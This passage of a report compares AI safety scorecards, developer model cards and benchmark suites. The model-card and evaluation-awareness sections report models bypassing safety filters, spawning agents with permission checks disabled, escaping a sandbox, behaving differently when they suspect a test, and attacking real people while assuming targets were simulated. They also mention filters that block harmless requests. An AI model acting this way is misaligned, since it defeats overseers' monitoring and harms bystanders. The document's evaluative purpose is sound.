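| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
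| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety had the lowest grades, and no company scored above a D+. Reviewers ranked three companies above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers, but found that even these had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI that might escape human control. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". In the safety frameworks domain, reviewers criticized the four leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause.

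Companies' conduct clearly affected several grades. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticizing it. They gave xAI an F in current harms after reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children. Alibaba did better than Meta in that domain because Alibaba's model performed well on safety benchmarks, while Meta had a record of child safety problems, including a $375 million jury finding.

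Changes since the winter edition are harder to interpret. That edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), graded eight companies, not including Mistral, and gave Anthropic the best score in every domain. In the summer edition, OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on major incidents and military use. And for the first time since the index began, xAI (now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*) did not return the survey. OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C is too small to mean much, since 0.02 more points would have kept it at a C+.

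### SaferAI's ratings of written policies

SaferAI's scorecard covers only company safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if they appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

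| Group | What the policy should contain | Highest score | Median | Best of all policies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a way to find new ones, and scenarios for how harm could happen | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, and measurable limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Protection against theft and misuse, and evidence that it works | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
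| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the public learns | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. The company could give a number of deaths for biological weapons, or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A description in words is enough for this criterion, but every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used terms such as "severe" without defining them.

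Researchers scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the policy doesn't mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". SaferAI weighted the criteria within each group by how important it considered them. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four groups, for an overall score of 34%.

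OpenAI came next with 33%, followed by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, and Nvidia and xAI 16% each. Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%) had the lowest scores. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer.

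These scores are low partly by design, because SaferAI took its standard from industries that have managed risk for decades. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This is good evidence that companies could write much better policies now, because each of those commitments already appears in a competitor's published policy, but it is weaker evidence that a single company would have the resources to keep them all.

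SaferAI gives credit for a promise even if the company breaks it. For example, xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also score well for setting a risk threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

The policies also change. Anthropic's score applies to the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update of SaferAI's online ratings to July 2026.

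In October 2024, SaferAI gave six companies scores out of five. Time reported that Anthropic came first with 2.2 and xAI scored zero. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told the magazine that the ratings would fill a gap until governments made their own assessments. This first edition also drew on model cards and research papers, but Stelling and colleagues later dropped these sources because large companies publish more of them, which could have given those companies an advantage.

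### Partnership on AI on the effects of models

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how well 13 organizations publicly document what happens once millions of people use a model, which neither scorecard covers in much detail. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote it after reviewing more than 150 sources, including papers and websites.

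They looked at four practices and rated the progress made between 2025 and 2026, separately for the leading organizations and for everyone else.

| Practice | Leaders' progress | Everyone else's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use the models | Significant | "Limited" and "Moderate" both given |
| Sharing research on effects on society, and helping others to do it | Moderate | Moderate |
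| Reporting incidents and violations of the company's rules | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

The report's web page shows the ratings twice, and for the first practice it rates the rest of the field "Limited" in one place and "Moderate" in the other. "Limited" fits better with the report's general finding that these organizations often lag in sharing information, but "Moderate" could still be correct.

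The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. For example, companies report sexual images of children that users create or upload, but the frequency of other misuse remains unknown. Companies have warned about risks to entry-level workers but published no research on the possible abuse of workers or on how they source labor. Some voluntarily report security incidents, which helps others detect threats, but often overlook wider harms to users.

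A company that runs its own service can study how people use it without compromising their privacy, but this is much harder for a developer whose model other people download and run. Partnership on AI found that practical difficulties reduce reporting on open models.

As in the Transparency Index, companies get credit for documentation, so one that published frequent, detailed accounts of harm caused by its model would be following the third practice well. The ratings also describe progress over a year, so an organization that already shared a lot could make less progress than one that had shared nothing. Because the ratings cover groups, a buyer can't use them to choose between two companies.

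Partnership on AI argues that public documentation matters more as laws and voluntary commitments increasingly lead developers to report to governments in private. A regulator can act on a confidential report, but researchers can't check it and users can't learn from it.

### Can readers trust the grades?

The AI Safety Index relies on expert judgment, which is a weakness. The Transparency Index's team published how often its two scorers agreed, but nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can calculate how often the AI Safety Index's experts agreed, because their individual grades are confidential.

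Expert reviewers can judge companies unevenly, as their treatment of military work shows. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI and Mistral were also seeking defense work. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which they criticized for "questionable military engagements".

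The Future of Life Institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments and that letting reviewers weigh the evidence freely makes full consistency harder to achieve. The advantage of this freedom is that an expert can treat a missing test for biological weapons as more serious than a missing watermark. SaferAI's method is a reasonable compromise because it also relies on judgment, but SaferAI publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

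The broad groups in the AI Safety Index are more reliable than the exact ranking. Google DeepMind is 0.69 points ahead of Meta, or about two steps on the letter scale, while Z.ai is only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba.

The Future of Life Institute is also an advocacy group. In early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation across the United States, and its index grades companies partly on how they respond to such regulation. The institute says independent experts without conflicts of interest decide the grades, and it publishes the evidence they used. But it chose the experts and the indicators, so its views can still influence the grades.

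The institute's priorities affect the severity of the grades much more than they affect the ranking. Removing the whole information sharing domain, which contains the indicators on lobbying and superintelligence, would leave the ranking unchanged except possibly for Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute included existential safety even though it acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Without that domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-, and the widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ would no longer hold.

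The other two publishers have ties to industry. SaferAI helped G42 write the policy that SaferAI then ranked third of twelve, and discloses this in a footnote. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the organization as a community that includes industry, academic and civil society groups.

A company that publishes nothing can fail even if it is careful in private. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report. It tries to limit the problem by grading companies on subjects for which evidence exists. For instance, it doesn't grade spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. It also surveyed every company, giving each a chance to supply missing information.

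Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law and noted that companies in China may make fewer voluntary promises because they deal with regulators in other ways. That is a fair caution about comparing policies, but it is a weaker excuse for the lack of published tests, since the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the most severe AI risks.

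SaferAI gives a zero when a policy omits a subject, but leaves out companies that have no policy. Mistral and Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish a policy and didn't, so they have no score, while Cohere published one and came last. The Future of Life Institute's approach is better on this point, because a company can't avoid a bad grade by breaking its promise to publish. But an F for a company that hasn't published a policy means only that the public has no evidence of adequate precautions, which is a good reason for a buyer to ask for evidence before signing a contract.

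## What do developers disclose in their own model cards?

Much of the evidence behind these grades comes from model cards, which at some companies have grown far beyond the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, dated 12 August, runs to about 40 pages. Anthropic's card contains far more about danger, including several unflattering findings, but both companies disclose little about how they made their models.

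### A long card and a short one

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer of them, and only people and organizations Anthropic has vetted can access it directly.

| Subject | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | xAI, Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | About 40 pages, from coding to healthcare | 21 pages, mostly on coding, office work and engineering |
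| Biological and chemical weapons | Could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but can't replace the rare experts needed for a new one | Below xAI's safety thresholds, with "limited actionable uplift" for a trained person |
| Hacking | Strongest overall of any model Anthropic has released | Some gains over Grok 4.5, mainly in defense |
| Loss of control | Tests for evading monitors and completing covert tasks, plus incidents from internal use | Tests for lying under pressure and for giving in to a user's wrong answer |
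| Safeguards | No critical jailbreak found for Fable, whose filters still block some harmless requests | Jailbreaks succeeded in 0.04% to 3.9% of attempts, depending on the test |
| External evaluation | METR on AI research, and other outside testers; most tests run in-house | Unnamed evaluators on hacking; Scale AI on refusals about radiological and nuclear weapons |

xAI explains that its card exists mainly to detail what Grok 4.6 can do, and it spends only 11 pages on safety. Anthropic spends about 125 pages on risks, safeguards and the model's behavior.

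xAI and Anthropic treat skill at AI research differently. xAI presents it as a strength, and its card sets no level at which the skill would become a concern. The card describes an earlier version of Grok 4.6 spending five hours speeding up its own chat service and working through 297 possible improvements. Three of the changes now run in the live product. Anthropic counts the skill among the dangers, since AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. It judges the risk low because Mythos 5.1 remains much less skilled than its human researchers, and it reports that tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this.

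Some of the findings Anthropic has published are unfavorable to it. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Through internal monitoring, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and, very rarely, launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it.

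xAI publishes unfavorable numbers too, but with little comment. On StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, the share of harmful requests that Grok answered rose from 1.5% for version 4.5 to 3.9% for version 4.6. Dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.90%. xAI also corrected its results on four tests five days after the card's date, and its list of changes doesn't give the original figures.

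xAI's model card includes a comparison that makes Grok look good. On the company's own hacking test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests, compared with 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is private, so outsiders can't check these results, and xAI left out Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Fable 5, though both appear in many of the card's capability charts.

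Even in a long model card, the developer decides how to interpret its own results. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the model's score fell within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are plausible, but they also mean the test can't show that the model is below the threshold. Results from a harder test would be more reassuring than Anthropic's explanation.

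### What both cards leave out

Anthropic describes its training data and methods in less than a page. It names broad sources, such as public web pages, private datasets and data generated by other models, but gives no amounts and doesn't name the suppliers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the models Anthropic released in June 2026, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. xAI, whose card is shorter overall, is almost as brief about data, but it discloses that it trained Grok 4.6 on anonymized records from users of Cursor, a coding tool. It also describes the model as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters.

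xAI thanks 14 outside organizations by name, nearly all for benchmarks of useful skills such as legal work and circuit design. It doesn't name the evaluators who tested an unrestricted version of Grok for hacking ability, and reports only that they "corroborated" its own results. Readers therefore can't ask those evaluators what they tested or whether they had any criticisms. This is the wrong way round, because independent confirmation matters most for dangerous abilities.

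Anthropic's card describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 inconsistently. In one place it says the model has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in certain fields, and in another it says the model has "no safeguards". This matters when testing for dangerous abilities, because any remaining safeguard could hide part of what the model can do. Anthropic does note throughout which of the two versions it tested. Some of its reasoning about risk is in a separate August report, which it published with redactions.

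### What a reader needs to judge one test

A test result is hard to interpret without details of how the developer ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six categories. Developers can use it as a checklist before they publish, and outsiders can use it to judge the result.

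xAI, for example, reports Grok 4.6's result on the Virology Capabilities Test in one short paragraph with two scores, 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and 65.5% for Grok 4.5. The test measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses.

| STREAM category | What a reader needs | What xAI discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability tested, the danger it relates to, the score that would cause concern, and a sample question | The ability and the general danger |
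| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the form of the answers, and how graders marked them | None of these, though it cites a source for the test |
| Elicitation | The version tested, its safeguards, and the methods for drawing out its full ability | The final version, at "high" thinking effort, without the safeguards of the live product |
| Performance | The score, the number of runs and the margin of error | The score |
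| Baseline | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison | Only Grok 4.5's score |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to study the results, and any disagreement among them | A conclusion about the biology tests as a group |

Without the number of questions and runs, readers can't tell whether the 1.9-point rise is a real improvement or chance. The missing human baseline is a more serious omission, because a score of 67.4% would be alarming if virologists averaged 30% but much less so if they averaged 90%.

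Scores also depend on the model's thinking effort. Raising Grok 4.6's effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased its score on an electrical engineering test from 53% to 60%. xAI reports biology results only at "high", so they may understate what the model can do. That would matter a great deal if the model were close to a threshold, but the card refers readers to xAI's safety framework for the thresholds instead of listing them.

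Developers could state how many questions a test had, and how well people did on them, without helping anyone build a weapon. Publishing a sample question does carry a risk, for the same reasons that led Anthropic to withhold some of its tests of Claude 4.

More detailed cards also fall short of the standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had gaps, with sample questions and full testing conditions among the weakest areas. The reports predate STREAM, so they show what developers chose to disclose without a common checklist.

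The hardest criterion for developers to meet may be stating what result would have changed their conclusion. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had people use the model on difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews model cards, agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's next biology threshold, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that readers still need to know what higher number would have triggered it.

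A single cutoff might be too crude for an assessment with so many measures. But a developer that sets no cutoff in advance can look at each new result and decide that it isn't quite high enough.

### Scoring and comparing whole cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores a model's documentation as a whole. It draws its categories from existing model cards, the EU's AI Act and the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Unlike the index, it gives some disclosures more weight than others. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total and critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, for 20%.

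The *AI Transparency Atlas* website now covers 48 models. The table shows its section scores for five of them and the totals calculated from its weights.

| Section | Weight | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 100% | 100% | 64% | 44% | 16% |
| Critical risk | 20% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 45% | 55% |
| Model details | 15% | 93% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
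| Model data | 15% | 87% | 100% | 60% | 87% | 87% |
| Intended use | 10% | 70% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted total | | 87% | 94% | 76% | 68% | 61% |

The scoring weights make safety gaps easy to see. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores about the same as GPT-5 on model details and data, but 26 points lower overall, mostly because of safety evaluation. The low weight for mitigations is harder to defend, since mitigations are how a developer addresses the risks it finds.

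The scoring rule is a bigger weakness. A model gets full marks for a subsection if the information is present and none if it is absent, so one sentence can score as high as twenty pages. This may explain why Grok 3 gets 100% for critical risk in the Atlas, although the Transparency Index gave the same model no points for risks or mitigations. The Atlas is a reasonable guide to which subjects a developer mentions, but not to how well the developer covers them.

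Readers who want to compare model cards can use Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which summarizes each model's abilities and safety evidence on a trading card. The set covers 28 models that nine labs released between April 2025 and September 2026. The summaries are useful because the original documents can be long. OpenAI's full model card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, which take roughly two hours to read.

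The set is too uneven for firm conclusions about the labs. OpenAI has nine entries and Anthropic seven, while xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have one each. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 count as two entries, although Anthropic covered both in one document. The set also includes only published cards, so it can't be used to identify models released without one.

### Missing, late and scattered cards

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared the tests that seven companies had reported for one model each. Anthropic had reported at least ten tests of biological and chemical risk for Claude 4 Opus, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1.

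Some developers publish a model card only after releasing the model. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came three weeks late, even though the company had promised at the Seoul summit to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety reports. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August.

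OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Kahn and Nolan. The argument has some merit, because a weaker model is less likely to help someone build a weapon. But businesses also build products on weaker models and need to know about faults such as bias or poor resistance to jailbreaks. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often cards are missing or late.

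Even a card published on time can leave readers to gather information from several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about known limitations and acceptable use. That card refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. These cross-references avoid repetition when nothing has changed, but a buyer has to open four documents and work out which statements apply to the current model. Google DeepMind also puts its full test results in separate safety reports and only summarizes them in its cards.

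The pace of releases makes careful documentation harder. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his 3 October essay in The Atlantic, in which he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI releases products so often that its staff have too little time to be careful. He also argued that the company's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

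Robinson blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. A model card describes one model at one point in time, so it provides little evidence about whether he is right.

### When the model recognizes the test

Even a complete and accurate card describes only how a model behaved in tests, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

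If a model behaves better when it identifies a situation as a likely test, its results will make it seem safer than it is in ordinary use. But a model might identify a likely test without behaving differently, so recognition alone doesn't prove that the results are misleading.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognizing a test affects what the model does, by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit of its behavior. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, which also includes cases where the model only considered that it might be in a test.

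Readers most need to know how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior, and in which direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either for Mythos 5.2. In its June card for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly higher awareness than in earlier models, but "only modest behavioral effects" so far. That is mildly reassuring about Sonnet 5, but a buyer can't assume the same holds for Mythos 5.2, a stronger model released five months later.

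A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

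Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows it thought the situation was simulated. This advice is relevant to xAI's honesty test, which doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That exclusion makes sense for fiction, but evaluators would need to apply it narrowly because a model may also treat a real situation as a game.

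A model that recognizes it is being tested could also distort tests of dangerous abilities by deliberately underperforming. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of this in Mythos 5.1. It also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the failure to detect deliberate underperformance less reassuring.

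## What can benchmark suites show without the developer's help?

Outsiders can test any model they can send prompts to, even if its developer publishes nothing about it. With a benchmark suite, they ask many models the same questions and compare the answers. Three well-known suites are HELM, from Stanford; AILuminate, from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes companies and academics; and COMPL-AI, whose makers turned duties in the EU's AI Act into tests. These suites give fairly good evidence about how often a released model answers harmful requests, weaker evidence about how it responds to skilled attackers, and no evidence about how its developer made it.

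### HELM: the same questions for every model

According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the original Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) covered 30 models from 12 organizations and 42 scenarios, or kinds of task. On 16 core scenarios, the researchers measured accuracy, bias, toxicity, efficiency and three other qualities, so a model could do well on one quality and badly on another.

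Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, applied the same approach to harmful behavior. They ran five benchmarks on 24 models, covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Version 1.17.0 has results for 81 models. Four of the five benchmarks work as follows:

| Benchmark | Prompts | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Blunt requests about self-harm, violence and illegal activity |
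| HarmBench | 400 | Requests for help with cybercrime, misinformation, or chemical and biological harm |
| Anthropic Red Team | 995 | Hostile prompts from old conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave |
| XSTest | 450 | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with similar prompts that really are unsafe |

The testers send each prompt to each model, and an automated judge rates the reply from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A model that scores 1 on 98 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and 0.5 on the other two would average 0.99. A rival with one more 0.5 would average 0.985, a difference too small to base a purchase on.

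This is now a common problem. The Stanford AIMS lab marks *SimpleSafetyTests* and the other three benchmarks in the table as saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the benchmarks barely distinguish between them.

HELM's version of a test can also be easier than the original. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM's testers ask for each harmful behavior directly, while the original test applied 16 methods of attack to the requests. A high HarmBench score on HELM therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, and a buyer shouldn't compare it with a score from the original test.

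HELM is also no longer growing. Stanford launched an Arabic leaderboard in December 2025, but the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page. The old results and code remain public, and volunteers maintain the software, but systems-analysis.ru reports that Stanford plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards. Models released since June 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, are unlikely to get an official score.

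### AILuminate: from 12,000 prompts to a grade

AILuminate covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide, hate, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts. A test then has four steps:

1. MLCommons sends the system 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each hazard, and records one reply to each.
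2. A panel of AI models judges whether each reply violates a written standard.
3. MLCommons calculates the percentage of replies that do.
4. It divides this percentage by that of a reference system and converts the result into a grade.

The reference comes from the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores, which guarantees that both earn at least a "Good".

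Hate is a convenient example. In MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the boundary between "Good" and "Fair" for hate is 16.7%. That boundary is always 1.5 times the reference, so the reference system must have violated the standard on about 11.1% of the hate prompts. Five imaginary systems would get these grades:

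| Violating replies to 1,000 hate prompts | Score | Score divided by reference | Grade | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.45 | Very Good | Up to half the reference |
| 120 | 12% | 1.08 | Good | Between half and 1.5 times |
| 200 | 20% | 1.80 | Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 400 | 40% | 3.60 | Poor | 3 times or more |

Every grade except "Excellent" is relative, so it can sound more reassuring than the underlying number. For indiscriminate weapons, the boundary between "Good" and "Fair" is 36.6%. A system could give violating replies to more than a third of those prompts and still be graded "Good". MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* page defines "Good" as the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot today. The true share of violating replies is probably lower, since the judges tend to overcount them, but a buyer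 who sees only the grade would not know either number.

Grades in different languages aren't comparable either. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a report from a draft Chinese test, puts the boundary between "Good" and "Fair" in the hate category at 49.4% violating replies. A system with 40% violating replies would be graded "Poor" in English but "Good" in the Chinese draft.

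The current edition of the MLCommons benchmark covers English and French, and MLCommons calls it version 1.1 on one page and version 1.0 on others. The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems from 2024, so they are now out of date. Two Claude 3.5 models were rated "Very Good", GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro "Good", and OLMo, an older research model, "Poor". None was rated "Excellent". More recently, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good".

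MLCommons has also drafted a jailbreak test, which compares a system's grade in normal use with its grade under attack. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers 39 systems. Under attack, 29 dropped by one grade and six by two, including five that went from "Good" to "Poor". The other four kept their grades. MLCommons left out the systems' names, so the results are useful as a warning about the whole field but not for choosing a product. It planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but in June its website still listed only the draft.

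### COMPL-AI: from a legal duty to a test

COMPL-AI starts from a law, the AI Act, whereas HELM and AILuminate start from kinds of harm. The Zurich startup LatticeFlow built COMPL-AI with ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria. According to Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, the researchers derived 12 technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act and linked those requirements to 27 existing benchmarks.

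*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) contains one such chain, which runs from the principle of technical robustness to a requirement for "robustness and resilience", and then to a test called BoolQ Contrast Set. The test consists of yes-or-no questions about short texts, with small changes of wording that can reverse the right answer. A model that answered 80 of 100 such questions correctly would have an accuracy of 80%, which would count towards its robustness result along with its results on other tests.

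The weak point of these suites is how they translate the law into tests. The AI Act doesn't mention BoolQ or set a pass mark for it, though a regulator might agree that a changed word shouldn't confuse a robust model. Other parts of the law have no good test. INSAIT acknowledges that copyright and users' privacy remain difficult to benchmark, and suggests that lawmakers refine the rules so they can be tested reliably. The Act also requires developers to write technical documentation, which nobody can check by prompting a model.

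In COMPL-AI's 2024 results, none of the 12 models fully met the requirements. These results are not a legal finding, because COMPL-AI is unofficial. It also predates the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

Another group has since turned the same law into quite a different set of benchmarks. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* grades 17 models on human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of harmful actions, "in conformity with the EU AI Act". In its preliminary results from early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 81 points and an A, while GPT-5.5 got 76 and a B. A company could do well on one suite and badly on the other, and its legal position would be the same. Both suites are better for finding a model's weaknesses than for showing that its developer complies with the law.

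### What a test can reveal that a document can't

The main advantage of a suite is that the developer doesn't choose the questions, whereas xAI chose those for the private hacking test in its Grok 4.6 model card. On HELM, every model answers the same prompts, and readers can look up individual prompts and replies.

Suites also produce evidence about companies that disclose little, such as Mistral. On AILuminate, Mistral Large 24.11 got a "Fair" on its own and a "Good" with Mistral's optional output filter. Ministral 8B, a smaller model, improved in the same way. These results gave businesses building on either model a reason to turn on the filter.

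Benchmark suites can also reveal excessive caution. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on HarmBench but badly on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. AILuminate has no such check. MLCommons accepts that a system could pass by refusing to answer, but believes such a system would be an outlier. That is reasonable for commercial chatbots, since few customers would pay for one that refuses everything, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a model that refuses somewhat too often.

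### What outsiders can't reach

A model's replies reveal very little about where its developer got the training data, or whether the developer paid for it or had permission to use it. A benchmark suite therefore can't replace the Transparency Index's questions about data.

Testers who use a company's online service measure the model and its filters together, and can't tell which of them blocked a request. They also can't see whether the company monitors accounts or bans people who misuse the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) points out that Anthropic can retune Fable's filters at any time, so a score may soon be wrong. A score measured without the filters would describe a model that the public can't use.

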